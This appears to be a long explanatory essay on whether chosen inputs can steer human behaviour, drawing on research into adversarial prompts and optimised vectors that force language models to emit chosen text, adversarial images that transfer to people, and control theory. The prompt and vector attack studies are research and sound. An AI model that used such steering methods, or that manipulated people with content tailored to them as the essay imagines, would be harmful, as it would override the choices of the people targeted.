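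There is less evidence from people, and it concerns how long the patterns last. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, followed two people with implanted electrodes as they repeatedly imagined the same reaching movements, one for 871 days and the other for 1,106. The underlying patterns remained stable throughout, though nobody was trying to change them. When Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022), in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, had people learn to control an interface through electrodes on the scalp, the patterns shifted as they learned. The computer model in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* fits both results. In the model, existing patterns determine what a network can adapt to quickly, while slower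 learning reshapes the patterns.

### The price of an unusual action

Regularity helps a manipulator with some actions and hinders them with others, because the probabilities of all the things Ana might do must add up to 1. If her routine makes some actions more likely, it must make others less likely.

Suppose a person's behaviour carries 10 bits per second, which gives her 2^100 possible ways to spend the next ten seconds. If all of them were equally likely, making any particular one certain would take at least 100 bits of optimisation. Now suppose that 1,024 of them are routine and equally likely, and that she does something else only once in 1,024 times. Each routine action then has a probability of almost 1 in 2^10, so making it certain takes at least 10 bits. If the remaining probability is split equally among the other actions, each has a probability of about 1 in 2^110, and making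 it certain takes at least about 110 bits.

| What the manipulator wants | If all actions were equally likely | With Ana's routine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular routine action | 100 bits | 10 bits |
| One particular unusual action | 100 bits | 110 bits |

Because the target has a routine, the manipulator needs 90 fewer bits to specify an ordinary action and ten more to specify a strange one. Even a short film could carry the extra ten bits. The monkey experiments suggest a more serious obstacle, because they indicate that the brain may be unable to produce some activity for at least an afternoon, however many bits the input contains.

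This trade-off doesn't hurt a fraudster who wants someone to pay a bill, because paying bills is routine. The attackers in "Trojan Sky" do much worse, because their victims have to convert other people with moans and hand movements that no healthy person makes.

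## How many outputs can chosen inputs reach in artificial neural networks?

An experimenter can put an artificial neural network back in exactly the same state before every trial, and can count its possible inputs and outputs. Nobody can reset Ana this way, so if she were shown a thousand films to find out which one makes her go to the bank, she would remember the earlier films while watching the later ones. The second line of the counting argument, that each input leads to one course of action, is an idealisation for people but can be exactly true of a network.

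Most of the relevant studies use *language models*, networks that predict how a text continues. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. If it always picks the most probable token, the same input always produces the same output.

The model first converts each token into an *input vector*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. Specifying an input vector takes 65,536 bits, because it has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Almost all possible vectors therefore correspond to no token, but an experimenter can still feed them to the network directly.

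### One vector, 1,568 tokens

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single vector can make a model produce. They chose a passage, left the model's weights alone, and had a computer adjust the numbers in one vector until the model predicted the passage from it. They did this for 50 passages at each of a series of lengths, and recorded the greatest length at which the model got more than 99 per cent of the tokens right. (The test supplied the correct preceding text at every step, so one mistake didn't spoil the rest.)

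For Llama-3.1-8B, that length was 1,568 tokens, or roughly 1,200 English words. The passages came from old books that the model had probably seen in training, but fan fiction published after the model's release gave the same result. For words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, the limit was 792 tokens.

The difference comes from how well the model can predict the text without help. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, that token carries one bit of unpredictability, and at a probability of 1/1,024 it carries ten. The total for a passage is the sum of the bits its tokens carry. Random words carry many more bits per token than prose does, so a shorter passage of them reaches the same total.

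| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random passage (tokens) | Bits removed, books | Bits removed, random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The last two columns show how much unpredictability one vector could remove. For the Llama models, the figure is nearly the same for books and random words, but for the Pythia models it is noticeably higher for random words. Kuratov and colleagues found that a model could reproduce a passage perfectly if the passage's total unpredictability was below a threshold particular to that model. Above the threshold, the vector still removed about the same number of bits and left the rest. A passage with 6,900 bits, for example, would have about 2,000 left over in Llama-3.1-8B.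 Whether a model can reproduce a passage perfectly therefore depends on how unpredictable the passage is to that model, and length matters only because longer passages usually have more total unpredictability.

The threshold also depends on the decoder. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the Llama model recovered passages more than three times as long. The limit rose almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 vectors Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens.

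### Which texts are out of reach

The single input vector that produced these three or four pages of text is 65,536 bits long. Kuratov and colleagues point out that this is more space than the passage would take up in an ordinary text file. The result therefore doesn't refute the counting objection.

There are about 2^65,536 possible input vectors and 2^26,600 possible output strings of 1,568 tokens, so the pigeonhole principle doesn't rule out any of those strings. It applies only to strings longer than about 3,860 tokens.

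Even so, nearly all the strings seem unreachable. A model choosing tokens at random from its own probabilities would produce a passage totaling 4,900 bits with probability 1 in 2^4,900. The probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, so at most 2^4,900 of them can be at least that likely. If the threshold is sharp, one vector can reach at most about one string in 2^21,700.

The sceptic's conclusion would then hold in this network, though the sceptic's premise is false there. But it would be little comfort to someone worried about what the model might write. Nearly all the unreachable strings are gibberish, and the passages that Kuratov and colleagues took from real books and stories were reachable. (The general bound on reachable outcomes doesn't by itself imply the threshold in these models, because its baseline would be a random vector rather than no vector.)

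The gap between 65,536 bits and 4,900 exists partly because many vectors can produce the same passage. When the researchers started from different random numbers, they got very different vectors for the same 64-token passage. Vectors partway between two successful ones produced errors in every case they examined, so the successful vectors don't form one continuous region.

### Prompts made of real tokens

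Earlier experiments studied *prompts*, the text that a user gives a model. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the model continue the passage with a chosen token. They tested three models with 7 billion to 40 billion weights.

The token that actually came next in the article was reachable at least 97 per cent of the time, and the model's 75 most likely next tokens were reachable at least 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole range of tokens, from most to least likely, they found a prompt for only 46 per cent of them in Falcon-7b.

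Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so a ten-token prompt carries 160 bits and a one-token target carries 16. There were 2^144 times as many prompts as targets, yet the search found no working prompt for more than half of the targets. Nobody can try all 2^160 prompts, so the search may have missed some that work, and the figures are lower limits on the reachable set. Unlikely targets weren't always harder to reach. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, and among the targets the search did reach, likelihood rank was only weakly related to the prompt length required.

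Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable for *self-attention*, the part of a *transformer* that lets the tokens in a text affect one another. Transformers are the design behind most language models. The existing passage pushes self-attention's output in some direction, and the prompt has to cancel the part of that push at right angles to the desired output. If that part is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The value of γ depends on the weights, the passage and the largest size a prompt token's vector can have. Because the limit grows with k, longer prompts leave fewer outputs out of reach. The proof covers only a single layer, but a full model has many layers with other operations between them.

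### The price of one output bit

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered input vectors directly, as Kuratov and colleagues later did, and measured how long a string of random tokens the altered vectors could make the model produce. The length grew in proportion to the number of altered vectors. In Pythia-1.4B, each altered vector controlled about 128 tokens, close to the 139 tokens of random words in the later study.

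The number of input bits needed for each output bit, χ, is

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

where d is the number of numbers in a vector, p is the bits in each number, κ is the number of tokens that one vector can dictate, and V is the size of the vocabulary. For Pythia-1.4B, the top line is 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits of input. The bottom line is 128 tokens at 15.6 bits each, or about 2,000 bits of output. The ratio is about 16.

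Across five Pythia models, χ ranged from 15 to 25, although the largest had 40 times as many weights as the smallest. That range doesn't hold for all models, since χ was 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1. Fort suggests that the models may not use all 16 bits in each number, which would make the true value of χ lower.

Fort also tried replacing ordinary tokens in the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Making the model output one random token took about 12 input tokens, two took about 17, and four took about 33. The longer outputs therefore needed roughly eight input tokens per output token. A better search might have found shorter inputs, but by the pigeonhole principle, no method could use fewer than about one input token per output token on random strings.

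A more capable model can get close to one for one without any clever search, because a user can ask it to repeat a string, just as somebody could ask Ana to read out a list.

### Famous quotations

When a short prompt produces a long text, the model has to supply the rest, which is evidence that it already contained the text or a rule for generating it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this as a test of memory. It counts a passage from the training data as memorised if some prompt with fewer tokens makes the model produce the passage exactly.

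They tried it on four kinds of text. Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations, such as "to be, or not to be, that is the question". It had also memorised some sentences from Wikipedia, mainly ones that appear many times on the internet. The researchers found no shorter prompt for any of their 100 strings of random tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training.

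The result for random strings is close to a mathematical certainty. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the pigeonhole principle allows at most one random string in about 50,000 to have a prompt shorter than itself. The result for news sentences is more informative, because ordinary English is a tiny part of all possible strings and short prompts could have covered it. Based on the search, they don't seem to, though Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter prompt than the ones they found may always exist.

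As in the jukebox example, the prompts select stored texts, here including quotations from Shakespeare. Larger Pythia models had memorised more of the quotations, as one would expect given their greater capacity. The researchers set aside prompts like "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long output by giving the model a rule to follow instead of selecting a stored text, much as a request to Ana can specify a goal.

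### Prompts as programs

In principle, a prompt can specify any rule that a computer can follow. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that there is a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. Computer scientists call a system with this ability *Turing-complete*.

The prompt in the proof is a program for a very simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what is on the tape, or stop. The transformer writes out a record of each step and uses it to work out the next one. Its weights can't store all the answers, because they are finite and there are infinitely many computable functions. The prompt can't contain all the answers either, because the same finite prompt has to work for every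 input that follows it.

Such a prompt selects a policy, since a program that reverses a list determines the output for every possible list. The theorem avoids the counting limit because the prompt for each function can be as long as necessary.

Qiu and colleagues chose the weights so that the transformer would run these programs. The proof doesn't show whether training on ordinary text would produce weights that work this way. It also assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that goes entirely to the best match, whereas real models spread attention across tokens. The proof lets the record of steps grow without limit, but Pythia-160M can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Similarly, even if people are in principle at least as programmable as a computer, as the sceptic concedes, they may still ignore most of the programs they receive.

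### Asking for a formal story

Chosen inputs often fall well short of fully controlling trained models, even on simple requests. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) distinguish between reaching an output from one starting point and *controllability*, the ability to reach every output in a given range from every starting point. In practice, they required this for at least 90 per cent of starting points rather than all of them.

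In one experiment, researchers asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each for stories at a chosen level of formality between 0 and 1. Another network scored each story's formality. If the score missed the target, the researchers told the model how much too formal or informal the story was and let it try again, for up to five turns in total. The conversations started from unrelated openings.

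None of the three models was fully controllable from the request alone. With five examples added, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable within the five turns, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, so a complaint that a story was too formal led to one that was not formal enough. Larger versions of Qwen did better, but without examples even the one with 14 billion weights missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

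Other tasks gave very different results. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing a string of a requested length, while the best image generator tested was typically off by three or four when asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background.

Other inputs could have worked where these failed, since Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that the requested formality levels were reachable with some input. They measured the range of outputs from a particular family of requests, all made from the same templates.

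Their method explains why it has to be so. They sample inputs at random and note which outputs appear. If an output has a probability p on each try, the chance of missing it m times in a row is (1 − p)^m. For N possible outputs, the number of samples that will catch every output with a probability of at least p, with a chance of error no greater than δ, is

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

(with N samples as the minimum). With ten levels of formality, a 5 per cent chance of error and p set at 1 per cent, this comes to 528 samples. But random sampling would almost certainly miss an output that needs one very rare input, as with random messages to Ana, and only a directed search has much chance of finding it.

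### Where people differ from networks

The directed searches in these studies relied on advantages that a manipulator wouldn't have with Ana. The most important is knowing the model's weights, which let a computer calculate how a slight change to each of the 4,096 numbers in a vector would affect the model's predictions, and then adjust all of them at once in a helpful direction. Nobody has a comparable description of a human brain. Knowing the weights may matter less for short prompts than for vectors, because Schwarzschild and colleagues got similar, though slightly worse, results from a random search that doesn't use this calculation. But a random search still needs a great many trials.

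Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps for each passage, which took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. The network starts each step in exactly the same state, so any difference in its output must come from the change to the input. Showing Ana a ten-minute film 5,000 times, with small changes each time, would take 52 days at 16 hours a day. She would also have changed by the second showing, so a difference in her response could just as easily come from boredom or a bad night's sleep as from the change to the film.

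An optimised vector also isn't much like a picture or a sentence. It matches no token in the vocabulary, so no user could type it. The nearest equivalent for a person would be to set the signal in every fibre of the optic nerve separately. The experiments with prompts are a fairer comparison with things that Ana might see or hear, and they achieved far less control per input. Even in those experiments, the sizes of the reachable sets are specific to the models tested, the largest of which had 40 billion weights. We can't learn from these experiments which sentences would work on Ana unless the same input affects both networks and people.

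Memory may make people easier to influence, even though it also makes them harder to experiment on. The weights of these models stayed fixed, so nothing of the input remained after a trial ended, whereas something Ana sees on Monday can still affect what she does on Friday. Among these studies, Fort's comes closest to measuring a delayed effect. Fort put random text between the altered vector and the output. In Pythia-70M, 100 tokens of random text made no visible difference to how many tokens the vector could determine. After 2,000 tokens, which is close to the model's limit, one vector could still determine about eight tokens, down from 24.

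## How far have optimised images and sentences steered people?

Inputs designed to fool artificial networks sometimes affect people too. Researchers lack a detailed description of the brain, but they can instead design a picture that fools several networks and then show it to people. An input designed for one system *transfers* if it also works on another. Transfer between networks is common, even when they have different designs and learned from different pictures.

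What these experiments mean for the counting objection depends on how many target responses the experimenter could choose from and how often people gave the chosen response.

### A spider that looks like a snake

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network a layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the human eye does. A digital photograph records each colour in each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the researchers changed these numbers by up to 32. People could see the changes, but they could usually still tell what the picture showed if they had enough time.

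The 38 participants in the experiment saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

In the most informative test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane, altered by up to 40 levels so that networks would call it a dog, with "cat" and "dog" as the only options. People chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs tested, which were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The bias was clear when they answered quickly, but not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

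The changes also caused more mistakes when one of the buttons was right. For example, participants often took one altered spider for a snake. This could have happened because the changes made the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also turned the same changes upside down before adding them to the pictures. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse when the changes were the right way up. A later paper by several of the same researchers describes what seems to be the same experiment, with identical numbers of participants, and estimates that the changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version.

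People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to correct its first impression, or that people may still be vulnerable to other images that researchers can't find with this kind of network.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

The later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reports experiments with no time limit and smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In one, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph. For example, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. The participants had to say which picture looked more like a cat.

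With changes of only two levels, people chose the picture that the networks favoured 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network that had played no part in designing the pictures chose the same picture 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaged over all four sizes of change, people's bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points.

When the researchers asked about trucks instead, the same pairs of pictures led to different answers, so people weren't simply choosing the clearer or stranger picture. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found biases in the direction the networks predicted.

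Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, puts the effect of the smallest changes at 2 to 3 percentage points. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he asked his audience to vote on one such pair of pictures and estimated that about 50 per cent more hands went up for the one altered towards "cat". That would be a 60 to 40 split, a much larger effect than the average. But this was one pair, and he had just told the audience that such pictures affect people.

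We can express this amount of control in bits. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the left or the right omelette gets the cat changes, and an onlooker who sees only the participant's answer tries to work out how the coin landed. If the participant chooses the cat-like omelette with probability P, regardless of which side it is on, each answer gives the onlooker

1 − H(P) bits

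where H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is the intended one. With complete control, P is 1 and the answer gives one bit. At 52 per cent it gives about 0.0012 bits, so the experimenter would need nearly 900 answers to convey as much as one fully controlled choice. At 85.3 per cent, the network's answer gives about 0.4 bits.

Even that small effect depended on asking a question that people don't face in ordinary life, such as which of two pictures of an omelette is more like a cat. When participants had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels.

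### From a dog to a crab

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much larger effects by using networks that are harder to fool. Engineers make such a network by generating small misleading changes to images throughout its training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Large enough changes still fool it, but they tend to look meaningful to people.

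Each picture was a set of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Gaziv and colleagues measured each change as the distance between two pictures, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers concentrated on changes of up to 30, because people can still recognise what a picture shows after random noise of that size is added. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift each number by about 20 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, about ten times the smallest change in the omelette experiment.

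In one experiment, 119 people recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. From a photograph of a dog, a computer made eight altered versions, one for each of the other categories. With changes of size 30, people chose the targeted category about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing.

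Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had no targeted effect on people, and neither did blending in a real photograph from the target category. The researchers designed the pictures without using anyone's responses. The method also worked on other starting images, with success rates of 55 per cent for pictures from the internet and 70 per cent for random noise.

| Study | Viewing time | Size of change, out of 255 levels | Possible answers | How often people gave the chosen answer |
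| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elsayed and colleagues, no right answer | 63 or 71 milliseconds | Up to 40 | 2 | More than 50% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Unlimited | Up to 2 | 2 | 52% |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | About 20 if spread evenly | 9 | 60% |

Choosing one of eight targets takes three bits. If people's mistakes were spread evenly over the other categories, each answer in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment would have given an onlooker roughly one bit about which target the experimenter had chosen. That is about 800 times as much as an answer about the least-altered omelette images.

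Stopping people from seeing the original category was easier than making them see a particular new one. When the only goal was to hide the dog, about 90 per cent of answers named something else. The result was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on a very brief glimpse. More precise control was harder. The researchers tried to make people divide their answers equally between two categories, such as frog and bird, and partly succeeded. Doing the same with three categories proved very difficult within the limit of 30.

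Gaziv and colleagues call these small changes "wormholes", because they lead from one perception to a very different one. They think a success rate of 60 per cent suggests that some pictures have no wormhole to some categories.

However, if you want somebody to answer "crab", you can show them a photograph of a crab. Nine ordinary photographs, one for each answer, would produce the nine answers more reliably than altered pictures of dogs do. The experiment therefore didn't add any answers to the reachable set. The researchers were surprised by how little they had to change a picture to move people from one answer to another.

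### Pictures made for one neuron

The cursor experiments left open whether a sight or sound could force activity that the monkeys couldn't produce at will. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, found that pictures can do this to some extent, at least in the visual system. They studied V4, an area of the visual cortex about midway through the brain's processing of an image.

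Researchers first showed ordinary pictures to monkeys and to an artificial network, and matched each recorded neuron to a part of the network that responded similarly. Then they used the network to design pictures meant to make a chosen neuron as active as possible, which didn't look like natural objects. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, these pictures made the chosen neurons about 40 per cent more active on average than natural images did.

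In a harder test on groups of five to 40 neurons, the researchers tried to activate one neuron strongly while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most of the neurons they tested, the neighbours' activity rose little. Selecting one neuron out of 40 amounts to about 5.3 bits, if it works every time. V4 contains millions of neurons, and the experiment gives no reason to think that anyone could set them all separately.

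MIT News reports that the network's predictions were also less accurate for the designed pictures, at about 54 per cent, than for natural images, at nearly 90 per cent. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for an image like the sky in Ngo's story, because the further an image is from the data used to build a model, the less the image's designer can trust the model's predictions.

Bashivan hopes that similar methods could one day treat mood disorders, if researchers had a good model of the neurons involved in emotion. Such a model would also help a manipulator. But V4 is far from the parts of the brain that make decisions, and the experiment measured how active the neurons were, not what the monkeys did afterwards.

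### Choosing from 1.8 million sentences

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with text. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner while the researchers measured the average response of the *language network*, a set of areas on the left side of the brain that people use to understand and produce language. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict this response from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a language model, as it processed the same sentences.

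Next, they used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences. They selected 250 that it predicted would produce the strongest response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 that it predicted would produce the weakest, such as "We were sitting on the couch".

Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. On average, their response to the first group was 85.7 per cent higher than to the original sentences, and their response to the second group was 97.5 per cent lower. Four other people read the sentences in blocks of the same kind, and their response was 12.9 per cent higher for the first group and 56.6 per cent lower for the second.

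These are averages over hundreds of sentences. For individual sentences, predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.43, so the predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Much of the rest came from differences between people and from measurement noise, which no model could have predicted.

Choosing a sentence at random from the best 250 of 1.8 million, instead of from all of them, is about 13 bits of optimisation. The researchers used those bits to raise or lower one quantity, the overall activity of the readers' language network. Their choice between strong and weak activity was one bit, and they weren't trying to control what the readers thought about or did.

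Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. Sentences that produced a strong response were mostly odd or ungrammatical, while those that produced a weak response were mostly plain. The researchers also had a computer rewrite random sentences to get the response they wanted. In two people, this raised the response by 57 per cent but failed to lower it, probably because many of the rewritten sentences were little more than lists of words, which the model had not been trained on.

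### The 1997 broadcast

One of the most dramatic effects of images on viewers happened by accident in December 1997, when an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed a few seconds of rapidly flashing red and blue light. Hundreds of viewers, most of them children, went to hospital, and some had seizures.

These seizures weaken two of the sceptic's arguments in the "Trojan Sky" thread. The sceptic doubted that one input would affect different people in the same way, but the same flashes caused seizures in many unconnected viewers, though most of the audience had none. The flashes also didn't have to look like anything to cause a seizure, so at least one kind of visual influence can bypass the sceptic's stage of recognition.

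But the counting objection is about how well an attacker can choose what people do, and triggering seizures allows very little choice. Someone who knew about the flashes could choose whether to broadcast them, which is at most one bit of control over a susceptible viewer. No version of the broadcast would have made the children walk to the kitchen or phone a relative. Unlike the glitchers in Ngo's story, people having seizures also don't recruit others.

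### Seeing a crab and doing something about it

None of the experiments tried to make people pursue a goal. The participants had already agreed to look at pictures or read sentences, and those who saw pictures had also agreed to press a button afterwards. The experimenters decided what the buttons meant. The pictures could influence which button someone pressed, but people pressed one because they had agreed to.

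A false perception could still affect what somebody does outside the laboratory. If Ana mistook a stranger on a video call for her sister, she might well send him money. But she would do so because she already wants to help her sister, so the stranger could get her to do only what she would do for her sister. He would also have little use for a subtly altered image if he could convincingly imitate her sister's face.

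The researchers worry more about small effects on many people. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on any one person can be reliable across a population, and that a computer can produce altered pictures automatically. Their results suggest that someone could make a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat. They leave open whether the same method could make the politician look more trustworthy. If it could, and if it moved an evenly divided electorate of a million people by two percentage points, 20,000 votes would change. The counting objection doesn't rule this out, just as it doesn't rule out influencing a choice between a Ford and a Toyota.

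Sohl-Dickstein regards the results as a warning. One of his largest medium-term fears about AI is targeted manipulation. If a system could use his online history to generate video, sound and text for his particular brain, he thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance". He sees adversarial images as an example of extraordinarily precise control over a neural system, and concludes that people may be susceptible to similar things "to some degree". That limited conclusion is reasonable, but the precise control in his example was over neural networks, and the effect on people in his own experiment was about a thousandth of a bit per answer.

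The sceptic in the "Trojan Sky" thread had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from transfer. The commenter who had made the bandwidth estimate said that adversarial images which work on many differently trained networks tend to look more reasonable to people. The sceptic replied that such images probably resemble the target by objective measures too. If the same image works on minds with very different structures, it must depend on something shared by nearly any system that is good at interpreting what it sees, rather than on an accident of one network's wiring.

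The experiments mostly support this. Elsayed and colleagues describe a picture of a cat altered so that networks would classify it as a computer from many angles. The altered picture also had features that looked computer-like to people. Images designed to fool more networks at once looked more like the target. Veerabadran and colleagues found that pictures designed with either of two very different kinds of network biased people in the predicted direction. They concluded that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

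Other researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), one experiment used pictures in which changes to as little as 2 per cent of the pixels, near the border, made a network misidentify the scene. In that experiment, 87 per cent of people identified the network's wrong answer more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found only weak agreement between people and networks, which seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and the answers on offer, agreement fell almost to chance. But a guess based on colour still relies on a resemblance, so the sceptic could accept either result.

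If transferred images work by resemblance, they can make Ana see something that isn't there but can't directly make her do whatever the designer wants. The number of things she can recognise then limits the number of useful images, as the sceptic suggested.

However, these experiments could not have found every kind of adversarial image. The researchers designed their inputs without measuring any brain's responses, except for the sentences and the pictures for monkeys, so they could find only images that exploit something networks and people share. An image that exploited a peculiarity of Ana's brain might have no effect on any network, in which case this kind of search would miss it. To find such an image, somebody would need a model of her particular brain, or would have to keep showing her images and watching what she did.

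## Can repeated interaction achieve what one exposure cannot?

Most of the calculations so far are for a manipulator who uses a single message or film. A real manipulator could write to Ana every day for a year, read her replies, and try something else whenever an approach failed. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because each input depends on her responses to earlier ones. In an *open loop*, he would send a fixed series of inputs regardless of her responses.

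Repetition might help him because he can send more bits, because he can learn about Ana from her responses, or because early messages change her in ways that make later ones work better. One of these can happen without the others. For example, if he shows her the same poster every morning, he sends almost no extra bits and learns nothing, but the poster may still change her.

Extra bits alone make little difference to the counting, because a fixed series of messages is equivalent to one long input. Ten messages of ten words carry 1,400 bits, as many as one message of a hundred words. The extra bits help a manipulator who cares only about what Ana does on Friday, since he can use every message from Monday to Thursday to influence it, but they don't help him dictate everything she does. One ten-word message a day carries 140 bits, while her deliberate actions in a waking day carry up to 576,000,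 and the ratio is the same after a year as after a day.

The pigeonhole principle also applies when an app can observe Ana's reactions. If the app shows her five clips in a row and chooses each from four options, there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible series, and she watches one of them whatever rule the app uses to react to her. An app that knew beforehand how she would respond to everything could have picked the same series without observing her. No app knows her that well, so feedback is valuable. Her reaction to the first clip may reveal whether she is cheerful or gloomy, and the app can then choose the second clip to suit her mood.

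Lasting change could matter much more. In discussing why the glitchers in his story are so clumsy, Ngo wrote that once the sky had captured somebody, the next step would presumably be to make them spend a lot of time staring at a region of it that would reprogram them in more sophisticated ways. He concluded that the ordinary glitchers might be "unrealistically incompetent". The commenter whose reading he had endorsed agreed, arguing that a captured viewer has unlimited time to receive corrections, so the glitchers must be a permanently failed attack, like a computer worm with a bug that has locked out its creators.

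If Ngo is right, the first input only has to make the viewer keep watching, which makers of video apps already aim for. The attacker then doesn't need a separate brief image for each behaviour he might want. At the 8 megabits per second quoted in the thread, one eight-hour night would carry about 230 billion bits. However, the first image still has to work, and the later ones have to do more than hold the viewer's attention.

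### What one observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain by observing the thing it controls. They measured success by entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the state the system ends up in. A controller that makes the final state more predictable has removed some entropy. Their main result is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

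ΔH_open is the most entropy that a controller can remove without observing the system, and ΔH_closed is the amount it can remove if it observes the system first. I(X; C) is the number of bits the controller learns about the system's state from that observation. Each bit lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A lamp with a push-button in another room works the same way. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the button doesn't change those odds. But if you look at the lamp first, you can make sure it ends up on. Looking gave you one bit of information, and using it removed one bit of uncertainty about the lamp's final state. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper on the same theory, calls a controller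 optimal when its gain equals the information it gathered, as it does here.

Touchette and Lloyd also considered chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow at every step. If uncertainty grows by at least λ bits per step under every available action, the controller must observe at least λ bits per step just to stop the growth. This could matter for people if, as the post on superpersuasion suggested, brains are as hard to predict as the weather. Suppose uncertainty about Ana's plans grew by ten bits a day whatever anyone said to her. A manipulator would have to learn at least ten bits about those plans each day to stop the uncertainty growing. That may not be hard, because a 20-word reply carries about 100 bits, though most of them might concern something else.

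The limit applies to one observation followed by one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that physicists have found analogous results for repeated actions on physical systems.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

People on LessWrong discussed a similar conjecture, that observing n more bits allows a system to perform at most n more bits of optimisation. They imagined giving the system a random goal, and measured optimisation by how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone, rather than by how predictable the outcome was. This is the same kind of measure as the one for the omelette pictures, and it shows how many different outcomes the system can choose between.

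The lamp fits the conjecture, because a person has one bit of control over whether it ends up on or off if they can see it, and none if they can't.

The person who had posed the question then found a counterexample, with help from another participant's suggestions. In it, a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password; otherwise the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who guesses the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of being right, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A sender who has seen the password gets the whole message through, so 50 bits of observation can add about a million bits of control.

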